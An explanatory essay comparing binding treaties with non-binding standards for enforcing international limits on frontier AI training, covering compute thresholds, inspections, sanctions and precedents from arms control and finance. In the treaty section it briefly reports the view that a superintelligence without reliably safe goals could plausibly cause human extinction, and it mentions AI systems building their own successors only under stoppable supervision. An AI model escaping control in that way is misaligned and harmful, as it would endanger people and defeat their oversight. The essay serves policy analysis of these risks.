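# Enforcing international AI rules: binding treaties compared with non-binding coordination

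## Enforcement between states and the AI training rules at issue

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies train them, mostly in countries that compete with one another for economic and military advantage. A government that restrains only its own companies risks letting foreign companies take the lead, which is a large part of the case for international rules on training. Any such rules need a way to deal with states that break them. Some people favor a binding treaty with its own enforcement body. Others would have governments agree on non-binding standards, leave national regulators to apply them, and rely on market pressure to penalize countries that fall behind. Both approaches draw on trade, banking and arms control, where states have tried several ways of holding each other to agreements.

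### How states hold each other to rules

A court inside a country can order the police to seize a company's property, but no comparable force backs agreements between states. The founders of the United Nations planned something closer to this in Article 43 of the UN Charter, which calls on members to sign special agreements that would put troops at the Security Council's disposal. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) pointed out in *Outcasting* that no state had ever signed one. When the council has authorised force, as in Korea in 1950 and against Iraq in 1990, willing member states have supplied the armies. Each of the council's five permanent members can veto such a decision, which in practice shields them and their close allies.

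Hathaway and Shapiro argue that critics who conclude that international law is not really law have generalised from the modern state, whose own officials enforce its rules, ultimately by physical force. Law can work without either feature. Medieval Iceland had an assembly, the Allthing, but no king and no police. Ordinary Icelanders enforced the law, mainly by denying outlaws the benefits of living among them. Hathaway and Shapiro call this outcasting, and they find it almost everywhere in international law. On this wider view, enforcement is any disadvantage that others impose on a party, or any benefit that they withhold from it, because it broke a rule. States have six main ways of doing this.

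The most direct means of enforcement between states is retaliation. Trade law has a regulated version, in which a state that wins a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) may get permission to withdraw trade benefits from the loser, up to an approved value. Retaliation also harms the state that uses it, and small states can rarely bear that harm when the target is a large state. Antigua won a case against the United States over online gambling and obtained the right to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but had not used it by 2011. Hathaway and Shapiro suggest that this was partly because the sum was small and partly because Antigua depended on the United States, which supplied 58 percent of its imports.

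Reciprocity is closely related to retaliation, but the legal scholar Andrew Guzman's theory of compliance, as summarised by the political scientist Thompson, treats them separately. A state may comply because it fears punishment, or because it fears that others will stop cooperating too. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, give the example of SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty on strategic arms. The Reagan administration announced in 1982 that it would not pursue ratification, yet both countries kept to the treaty's limits for several years, each on condition that the other did the same. Reciprocity works less well when a breach harms everyone. If one country makes too many ozone-depleting chemicals, it does not help for others to make more of them, and it would not help to respond to an unsafe AI training run with another. The threat of another unsafe run might still deter a government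 that cares mostly about staying ahead.

Loss of reputation works more slowly. A state known for breaking promises has more trouble finding partners for the next agreement, and other governments may treat it worse in the meantime. Guzman and Meyer note that the offender's loss benefits nobody, including the victim of the breach. Existing international AI guidelines also depend mostly on reputation. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, writes that they rely on reputational incentives, public scrutiny and companies' internal governance, and warns that firms or states might ignore the guidelines under strong commercial or political pressure.

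Loss of market access can be a stronger penalty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that limits ozone-depleting substances, allows its parties to trade certain of those substances only with each other. A party that violates the limits can lose its trading rights. Hathaway and Shapiro consider this clever design because everybody shares the benefit of good behaviour, and the negotiators added a private benefit that members could take away from an offender. A training agreement would need a similar benefit to withhold, most obviously access to advanced chips, cloud computing or customers. The penalty fails against a country that is already isolated. Hathaway and Shapiro's example was Burma, from which other states had few benefits left to withdraw in 2011.

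A state excluded from a club loses its seat, its vote or access to the club's services. For example, a member of the World Health Organization that does not pay its dues can lose its vote in the organisation's assembly. The threat of exclusion is stronger when the club has more members, or more important ones, because the state then has more to lose.

The last method uses domestic courts and regulators. Governments write an international rule into national law, and officials then apply it to firms using fines, licences and, if necessary, the police. For example, under the main treaty on pollution from ships, officials in any member's port can inspect a foreign tanker and forbid it to sail until its owner repairs it. If the crew tries to leave anyway, the port state can seize the vessel. This method suits AI because companies, rather than governments, do most frontier training. It is weak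 when a government wants its companies to break the rule, because that government also controls the regulator.

All these methods depend on someone noticing the breach. Rules against discharging oil at sea were long hard to enforce because inspectors could seldom trace a slick to a particular ship. How well outsiders could detect a forbidden training run is a disputed technical question.

### Hard and soft law

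Rules between states also differ in legal form. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rates agreements on three dimensions. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who co-wrote the paper, also used this scheme in their work on hard and soft law.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds a state. At the high end, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes an embassy's archives inviolable at all times and in all places. At the low end, the signatories of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and human rights, made clear that they did not intend it as a legal agreement. Many rules fall in between, including most arms control treaties, which let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

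Precision is the degree to which a rule leaves no doubt about what it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, while "do not drive recklessly" is vague. A vague rule can work well in a country whose courts gradually settle its meaning. There is often no such court for disputes between states, and Abbott and colleagues observe that the governments subject to a vague rule then usually interpret it themselves. One advantage of putting a number in a rule on AI training is that it leaves governments less room for interpretation.

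Delegation is the degree to which states give a third party the authority to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes. The three dimensions can vary independently. For example, the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority.

Scholars disagree about where soft law begins. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, follow Abbott and Snidal in counting an instrument as soft if it is weak in obligation, precision or delegation, which would make the 1963 test ban partly soft. Guzman and Meyer stay closer to the usual legal definition, which depends only on obligation. The legal definition is more convenient for AI, because the dispute is largely about whether states should bind themselves. It defines hard law as rules that legally bind the states that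 accept them, usually through a treaty, and soft law as agreed standards or commitments that are not legally binding. Precision and delegation then describe how a hard or soft rule works.

Four regimes recur in arguments about AI agreements. The WTO administers the main global trade agreements. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors to set standards, including how much loss-absorbing capital a bank must hold. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which a group of governments set up in 1989, sets standards for countering money laundering and terrorist financing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear programmes to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Abbott and colleagues rate the WTO's agreements high on obligation and delegation, and mostly high on precision. The other ratings below are judgements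 that apply the same criteria to each body's rules and powers.

| Regime | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | High | Mostly high | High: panels and an appeals tribunal, now without members, judge disputes | The winning state withdraws trade benefits |
| Basel Committee | Low | High | Low: members review each other's rules | Critical reviews and pressure from markets |
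| FATF | Low | Medium to high | Low to medium: members evaluate each other and decide by consensus | Public listing, after which others restrict dealings |
| IAEA | High | High | Medium: inspectors verify and a board of member states rules on compliance | Referral to the UN Security Council |

### Binding rules and enforced rules

A high obligation rating in the table does not necessarily mean that a regime is strongly enforced. Abbott and colleagues deliberately kept that assumption out of their definition of legalisation. They argue that if "legalised" already meant "obeyed", nobody could investigate whether legal form makes states more likely to obey. Compliance is also separate from enforcement, since a state may follow a rule merely because it never wanted to do what the rule forbids.

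Iran's nuclear programme shows that a rule can have some of these properties without the others. Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA legally obliges it to account for its nuclear material and admit inspectors. On September 9, 2026, the agency's board voted to refer Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years according to *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026). In its resolution, the board regretted that Iran had done nothing in 12 months to remedy the breach (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors had been unable to reach key sites since Israel and the United States attacked the country, and Iran blames those attacks for the whole situation. The referral passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions (Al-Monitor, 2026). Russia and China voted against it, and either can veto any new penalty in the Security Council.

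Iran's breach did have consequences. In November 2025 the UK government (2025), speaking also for France, Germany and the United States, told the IAEA board that the Security Council had recently reimposed six earlier resolutions on Iran. These ordered Iran to suspend all uranium enrichment and required every UN member to carry out the restrictions. The rule was binding, an international body had found a breach, and penalties followed, but ten months later Iran still had not complied.

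Money laundering standards work in nearly the opposite way. Under the FATF's *Mandate* (2019), membership creates no legal rights or obligations. Members nonetheless submit to published peer evaluations, and together they identify "high-risk" jurisdictions and coordinate action to protect the financial system from them. A country identified as high-risk may find that its banks struggle to do business abroad, even though it has broken no treaty.

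The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force under its *Charter*, but members commit to put its standards into their domestic law by an agreed date. Once a country has done so, a bank that holds too little capital is breaking national law and its supervisor can act against it, even though the standard is still not legally binding between states. Brummer (2010), in *Why Soft Law Dominates International Finance*, argues that financial rules can for such reasons be "harder" than their legal status suggests, although he also finds structural flaws in them that the WTO largely avoids. Advocates of AI coordination without a treaty body have something like the Basel arrangement in mind. It is much less certain that the arrangement would hold for a rule that a major power badly wanted to break.

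### What a rule on frontier training could require

Proposed international rules on AI training range from reporting requirements to a pause on the largest runs. A reporting rule, the lightest, requires a developer to tell a regulator that it plans or has finished a large training run, and to give details such as the run's size and the security around it. A testing rule requires the developer to check a model for dangerous abilities, such as cyberattack or weapons design, before releasing it or at set points during training. Under a licensing rule, the developer must get permission before it starts a run, and the regulator can attach conditions or refuse. A cap forbids any run above a certain size. A pause stops the largest runs, either for a fixed period or until some condition is met, such as agreement among experts that developers can control the resulting systems.

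These requirements need very different kinds of enforcement. A company can file a late report the next week, and a regulator can order a missing test. But a breach of a cap or a pause leaves behind a finished model that its owner can copy, hide or use, and a later fine does not undo the training. The threat of trade penalties can work even after years of delay, because its aim is to make a government withdraw an offending measure. Enforcing a cap would be useful mainly for deterring a training run or stopping it while it is under way.

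All five kinds of rule could be binding or non-binding, and creating an international organisation does not determine which. Erdélyi and Goldsmith, for example, proposed an international AI organisation that would begin as a forum for discussion and standard-setting, but left open whether the rules should be binding.

### How the compute threshold works

Each of these rules has to specify which models it covers. Regulators would like to single out the most dangerous ones, but nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before its developer has trained it. Many proposals therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. More computation has generally gone with greater ability, and a developer can estimate the amount in advance. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or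 multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. (Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures speed. A threshold concerns the total.)

A standard estimate needs only two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that the model processes during training, counting repeats each time:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

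The 6 is approximately the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. For models that use only part of their network on any given token, only the active parameters count.

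Take a model with 400 billion parameters that a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, using the whole network each time:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This amount of computation is above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but below 10^26, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. If states chose the lower threshold, the developer would have to follow the rule. If they chose the higher one, it could use nearly 2.8 times as much computation before the rule applied, for instance by training a model with about 670 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens. The choice of threshold therefore matters a good deal. States would also have to settle how to count later rounds of training and other ways of improving a model, because the formula covers only the main training run.

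A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would need about 2,850 years to finish the example training run above, and 16,000 of them working together would need about 65 days. Rules at either threshold would directly affect few firms, because only a few companies can pay for that many advanced chips and the staff and electricity to run them. They would also directly affect few states, because most of those companies are in the United States or China.

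## The case for a binding treaty with an enforcement body

Because most frontier developers are in the United States or China, a treaty could cover most of the largest training runs without binding many governments. Its advocates want inspectors, a body that judges suspected breaches, and penalties known in advance. The most detailed version of their case comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article.

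### Why advocates do not trust promises

The argument starts from the claim that a single breach could be irreversible. Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe nobody knows how to give such a system reliably safe goals, and that building one with current methods would plausibly lead to human extinction. Many experts put the chance of AI causing extinction at around 10 percent. Scher and colleagues think even this figure justifies a halt, since governments already take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

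Scher and colleagues contrast this with nuclear weapons. Most states have given up the right to build nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear powers low. A nuclear treaty can be worth having even though four states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, acquired weapons despite it. But Scher and colleagues consider one superintelligence as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so their treaty has to stop a forbidden training run before it finishes.

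Readers who think extinction is unlikely will find this less persuasive. Scher and colleagues reply that a halt would also reduce other dangers, including mass unemployment, AI-assisted weapons development and military instability. That is probably true, but a treaty against those harms could survive an occasional breach, and such drastic enforcement would be harder to justify.

The gain from racing also makes promises fragile. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because it would go ahead without him. Governments face much the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, developers in another country might catch up in a couple of years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements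 to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months. With margins this small, a government that kept its word while its rival cheated could lose its lead before it learned of the breach. (Whether states would cheat under such conditions is partly a question for game theory.)

Advocates also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975 and has no inspectors, as an example of what happens when rivals rely on each other's word. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, which employed over 50,000 people and prepared some of its germs for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western intelligence agencies learned how large the programme was only after two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. Scher and colleagues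 expect similar suspicion over AI, with the United States and China each assuming that the other is hiding chips.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a finding by Steven Hoffman and colleagues that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. This supports the case for enforcement only weakly, because governments may be more willing to accept penalties in treaties they already intend to keep.

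### How the 2025 draft would limit training

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. At first, they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would set policy and decide by consensus. They could admit others later. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow the two powers, partly because only members could own large AI clusters or easily buy AI chips. Taiwan, which manufactures most of those chips, could join in practice without signing. It likewise accepts IAEA nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

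The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must notify the coalition beforehand and give it access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, after checking that the developer uses only methods from an approved list. If the model shows worrying abilities during training, the coalition's technical staff can order a pause. Smaller runs need no approval, and the coalition can exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

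These limits are very low by current standards. The run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier worked example would be 36 times the threshold for the ban. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would also have been illegal. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the existing frontier because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. They cite an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what now takes about 8 × 10^25 (3^4 = 81). The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but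 argue that a compute limit would not remain effective without these restrictions.

The draft sets a separate limit for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall the released models, so the draft limits efforts to improve them. It treats any further training of a model from before the agreement as "post-training" and bans such training above 10^23 FLOP. People could still run the old models. Scher and colleagues accepted this because, as of August 2025, they did not think existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer just by running. Models have become far more capable since then. Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require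 more invasive measures.

A training limit is hard to enforce if governments do not know where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia) must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Members have 120 days to find and register these clusters, must update the register every 90 days, and must give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Owners keep their chips and can still use them for permitted work, such as running older models. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which makes an unregistered cluster of that size a poor way to break the ban. The main technical difficulty is finding larger hidden clusters. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and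 Barten (2026) expect this to become intractable as less computing power is needed to break the ban.

A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the inspections, track chips and maintain the list of approved training methods. The Executive Council would appoint its director-general for four years, and either the United States or China could veto its decisions. The technical body would also rely heavily on national intelligence agencies for information and have to share everything it learned with both countries, so it would not be very independent.

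### How the draft would deal with a breach

Under the draft treaty, a government that suspects another of breaking the rules first notifies that government, the Executive Council and the director-general, all at once. The suspected government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If its answer does not settle the matter, the complainant can ask the council to rule and to order a "challenge inspection" of the suspected site. The host government must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

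Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states must first try milder measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be proportionate, and the state taking it must publish its aims and the conditions under which it will stop. That state may not annex territory or try to change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

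These measures apply equally to states that never joined and states that left. The draft lets members withdraw with 12 months' notice under the "supreme interests" clause common in arms control treaties, but a departing member must first hand over or disable its large clusters.

The weakest part of this procedure is the rule that the council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus. The draft makes no exception for a council member under suspicion, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but members cannot refuse a challenge inspection under that treaty. As Wasil and colleagues explain, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours.

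If this happened, the two powers would still have inspectors at each other's declared facilities and spies looking for undeclared ones, and a refusal would itself be suspicious. But the remaining steps are largely up to individual governments. Any member may take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" without the council's permission, and the council reviews them only afterwards. In a dispute between the two leading members, the ultimate penalty would be for one nuclear power to attack the other's data centres. It is hard to know whether either government would believe such a threat, and a mistake could be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues argue that states may act this way anyway, and that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and allows the treaty to limit the use of force.

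Using force against non-members raises a further legal problem. The draft relies on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far it permits pre-emptive force. A training run in a country that has not signed the treaty would be a difficult case. Scher and colleagues also cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. The strikes show that some states will use force to stop a dangerous programme, but inspectors lost access afterwards, so an attack can also make it harder to find out what is left.

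### Three other treaty proposals

The other main proposals contain much less about punishment. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and regulate it above 10^21. States would report suspected developers to the UN Security Council and settle disputes with each other by peaceful means of their choice. The text has no clause on penalties and leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. In a companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil suggest that the United States and the United Kingdom first adopt caps at home. A multinational consortium would eventually enforce the global cap and be the only body allowed to build models above it.

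Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty", which would allow large training runs to continue unless auditors found them too dangerous. The treaty would leave the compute threshold to AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test models, and the institutes would revise it as needed. They would examine models above the threshold during training, and if they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to pause the work. An international institution might carry out inspections, but states would remain responsible for enforcement. This is less intrusive than a ban, but safety institutes generally belong to governments, and a government determined to continue a run might pressure its own institute.

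A framework convention would postpone most of these choices. States would first agree on broad aims and institutions, then negotiate detailed protocols, as they did with the UN climate convention. Scholefield and colleagues summarise two such proposals. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend listing the future protocols at the outset, with deadlines for negotiating them, so that the convention does not stay too vague. They would also specify verification methods and create an institution from the start, and attract members with market access and a share of AI's benefits. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would set limits by risk instead of FLOP. Above a "tolerable" level of risk, only an international laboratory could develop models, and above an "unacceptable" level, nobody could until adequate safeguards existed.

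| Proposal | Threshold | Who decides | Penalty | Entry condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training); approval above 10^22 | The US and China by consensus, advised by a technical body | Loss of hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | None stated |
| Miotti and Wasil | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; regulation above 10^21 | Member states, at least yearly | None stated; suspects reported to the Security Council | 60 days after the second ratification |
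| Scholefield and colleagues | Set and revised by AI safety institutes | AI safety institutes | Paused training; none stated against governments | Members must include the US and China |
| Framework convention | Levels of risk in Cass-Beggs and colleagues' version | Members, through later protocols | Mainly left to protocols; market access as an incentive to join | A broad treaty first, protocols later |

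Other proposals use figures between these or above them. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Robert Trager and colleagues suggest regulating models from 10^24 FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25. Tolga Bilge would reserve training above 10^23 for a joint international laboratory and ban it altogether above 2.5 × 10^25. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would pass 10^21 FLOP in under 18 hours but would need about 20 years to reach 10^25. A rule at 10^21 could affect many university laboratories, while a rule at 10^25 would affect a handful of companies. The proposals also differ in what happens above the threshold, and developers may find a lower threshold that requires only an audit easier to accept than a higher one that bans the work.

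### What nuclear and chemical weapons bodies can do

Advocates often model their proposed institutions on the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Wasil and colleagues studied both, along with the START nuclear arms treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on arms and technology exports. They concluded that the IAEA and the OPCW can only report violations to the UN Security Council, which then decides what to do.

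This is slightly too strong for the OPCW. Its members can also suspend a state's rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention and recommend sanctions, as Wasil and colleagues note. They used the power of suspension against Syria in April 2021, after it had continued to use chemical weapons despite joining the convention in 2013. But Russia protected Syria with its veto in the Security Council, and as of 2024 there had been little accountability for the attacks.

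Referral has sometimes achieved more. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA then inspected the sites, found violations and reported them to the Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations led to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring. Iran initially kept to the deal even after the United States withdrew in 2018, but it complied less and less as American sanctions intensified. The major powers got results when they acted together, but the deal came 13 years after the first exposure, while the large training run in the earlier example would take about 65 days.

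Referral to the Security Council would also work poorly against the countries that matter most for AI, the United States and China, because both have vetoes there. Miotti and Wasil's treaty could therefore do little if either country backed a forbidden training run. This is a good argument for giving an AI body powers of its own, but states have rarely granted such powers, and Wasil and colleagues leave open which ones an AI body should have.

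Scher and colleagues' two-member council on AI could break down if the United States and China fell out over Taiwan or trade. Something similar happened to New START, a nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia managed through a joint commission that worked by consensus. By early 2023 the commission had not met since October 2021, and Russia had halted inspections. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could properly check the other. Adding members to the AI council would not necessarily help if it kept its consensus rule. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has more members but also works by consensus, Russia has blocked updates to the export lists, and the others have no formal way to expel it.

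These cases support inspections more strongly than centralised punishment. Inspectors confirmed what Iran was doing, while a huge programme went undetected under the biological weapons treaty, which has no inspectors. But the IAEA's inspectors needed an outside tip before they started looking in the right places.

### Slow ratification, changing technology and sovereignty

Critics doubt that governments could agree on a treaty in time. Scholefield and colleagues cite Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, who call negotiation and ratification a "painstaking process" and expect non-binding agreements to come first. The Biological Weapons Convention took nearly three years to enter into force after it opened for signature, although it did not require inspections. START II never entered into force. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a three-year delay would make a given compute limit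 27 times more permissive.

A treaty could begin with a small group of states. Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty, for example, would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, and other states could join later. But because any two states would be enough, the treaty could take effect without covering any frontier developers. It makes more sense to require the United States and China from the start, as Scholefield and colleagues do, even though either country could then keep the treaty from taking effect.

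States can also apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for ratification, if its text allows this or the negotiating states agree. The main trade agreement before the WTO, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, operated provisionally from 1948 until the WTO replaced it in the 1990s. Scher and colleagues' draft has no clause on provisional application, though it would be easy to add one. A government can usually end provisional application by announcing that it will not join, so provisional application takes effect sooner than ratification but is a weaker commitment.

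Scher and colleagues instead suggest building up to the treaty in stages. The American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration and begin to track chips. They would then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits and test ways of verifying them. The early stages are mostly soft law, so supporters of a treaty and of looser coordination could agree on the next few steps while disagreeing about the final goal.

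Another objection is that treaties are hard to amend, while AI changes quickly. States have never formally amended the NPT or the Outer Space Treaty. The usual answer is to keep the main obligations in the treaty and put the details in technical annexes, which members can change more easily. The Chemical Weapons Convention separates full amendments from administrative and technical changes. Miotti and Wasil propose a threshold that members would review at least once a year. Scher and colleagues would let the director-general change thresholds immediately when delay would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

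This answers the problem of speed convincingly but makes the problem of sovereignty worse. In Scher and colleagues' draft, even full amendments take effect once the council agrees. If the United States and China were still the council's only members, they could rewrite every other country's obligations. Many governments would presumably want a vote, or at least a right to opt out, and either would slow the process again.

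The sovereignty objection also applies to inspections, not only to voting rules. The draft would give foreign inspectors access to some of the most valuable commercial and military facilities in the world. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for biological weapons, partly to protect proprietary information and partly because it thought violators could still hide their work. Scher and colleagues try to make inspections less intrusive by letting inspectors rely more on automated monitoring at sensitive sites, allowing data centres to remain in private hands, and limiting each country to 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

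Finke argues that states have accepted such intrusions when they were afraid enough. NPT members agreed to IAEA inspections, an unprecedented degree of international control, because they considered nuclear war an unacceptable risk. By the same logic, governments that took the danger from AI as seriously would worry less about sovereignty. This is plausible, but it means a strict treaty depends on governments coming to see AI as that dangerous, which they have not yet done. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

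Finke also warns that governments are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little freedom, and therefore recommends making withdrawal easier. States could withdraw on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. That would allow members to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Miotti and Wasil would require six months' notice. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice and the surrender of large clusters. Those terms would make leaving almost useless to a government that wanted to race, but they would also give it a strong reason not to join.

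## The case for shared standards enforced by national regulators

Supporters of a looser system also start from the lack of political will for a treaty. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope for now of a binding US–Chinese treaty on the pace of AI development, because each country seems to believe it must outrun the other. In a *Foreign Affairs* article of December 3, Trager (2026) proposes that governments meanwhile set up a system in which an international body writes safety standards and each country enforces them on its own companies. Countries that failed to enforce the standards could lose access to AI technology from the rest.

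### Why advocates would start without a treaty

Trager thinks governments could build such a body within months because they would have no treaty to ratify. The main precedent is the FATF, which began with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. Its members adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks, and Trager wants an AI body to respond to new incidents just as fast. That speed is an advantage over a treaty whose amendments need ratification. Some delay would remain because each member would have to change its own rules, and some regulators would need a new law first.

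Advocates also want to keep foreign inspectors out of AI companies. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) developed an earlier version of the proposal. They warned that an international body examining the most advanced companies would probably spread their technical secrets, since it would need deep access to judge whether a system was safe. If each government supervises its own companies, the United States and China do not have to trust each other with knowledge of how their models work. Both governments would probably find this easier to accept than the joint inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

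Some secrets could still leak through the standards themselves. To choose a sensible compute threshold, for example, officials may need to know how efficient the newest training methods are. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a standard without giving the technical reason, but concede that other countries would find the recommendation less persuasive.

National regulators can also act quickly against a company on their own territory. In June 2026 the US government put two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide overnight, the South African news site TechCentral reported. It restored access about two weeks later, after a negotiation that Anthropic said had no rules or protocol. An international body probably could not have moved so fast, and an agreed standard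 would have given both sides rules to refer to.

Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards, national authorities apply them, and each country decides whose aircraft to admit. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries meet the standards and can ban airlines from those that do not. China accepts a foreign pilot's licence only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. Trager and colleagues note that worldwide accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold.

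Better aircraft presumably explain much of that improvement. ICAO is also a treaty body, as is the International Maritime Organization, which Trager cites as a model from shipping. Of the three, only the FATF shows that such a system can begin without a treaty.

### How Trager's system would work

The process would begin with a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers. The participating governments would then write the standards together. Trager suggests that the standards could forbid developing models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and could require companies to accept outside monitoring and safety tests. They could also allow AI systems to develop their own successors only under strict supervision, and only if people can stop the process.

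Each member would then write the standards into its own law, as Basel Committee members do, and its regulators would apply them to companies.

The international body would certify the countries that met its standards and publicly flag the others. Part of its work would be easy because it would judge governments instead of companies. Trager points out that American laws and executive orders are public, so the body could find out whether the United States makes companies report AI incidents without sending inspectors to California.

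It is much harder to tell whether a government applies its laws. Trager proposes collecting data from the companies that supply computing power to frontier developers, and having leading developers agree to share some information directly. This would help when a government is honest but its regulator is weak. If a government were secretly encouraging a forbidden training run, however, it would control many of the companies supplying the data.

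Members could penalize a country that fell short of the standards by restricting trade with it. They could refuse AI products and services whose supply chains ran through badly regulated countries, and refuse to sell those countries advanced chips, cloud computing or the most capable models. Many governments would have something to withhold. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, Germany makes sophisticated optical equipment, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply materials for chipmaking.

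This threat would probably work well against a country that wanted to build large data centres but had no chip industry. It is less convincing against the United States and China, although Trager expects both to join, especially if their trading partners do. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so it is hard to imagine either cutting off American developers.

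China might have less reason to comply with shared standards, because the United States already restricts its access to advanced chips for strategic reasons. Trager and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for exports of these chips. China might therefore meet every standard and still not get them.

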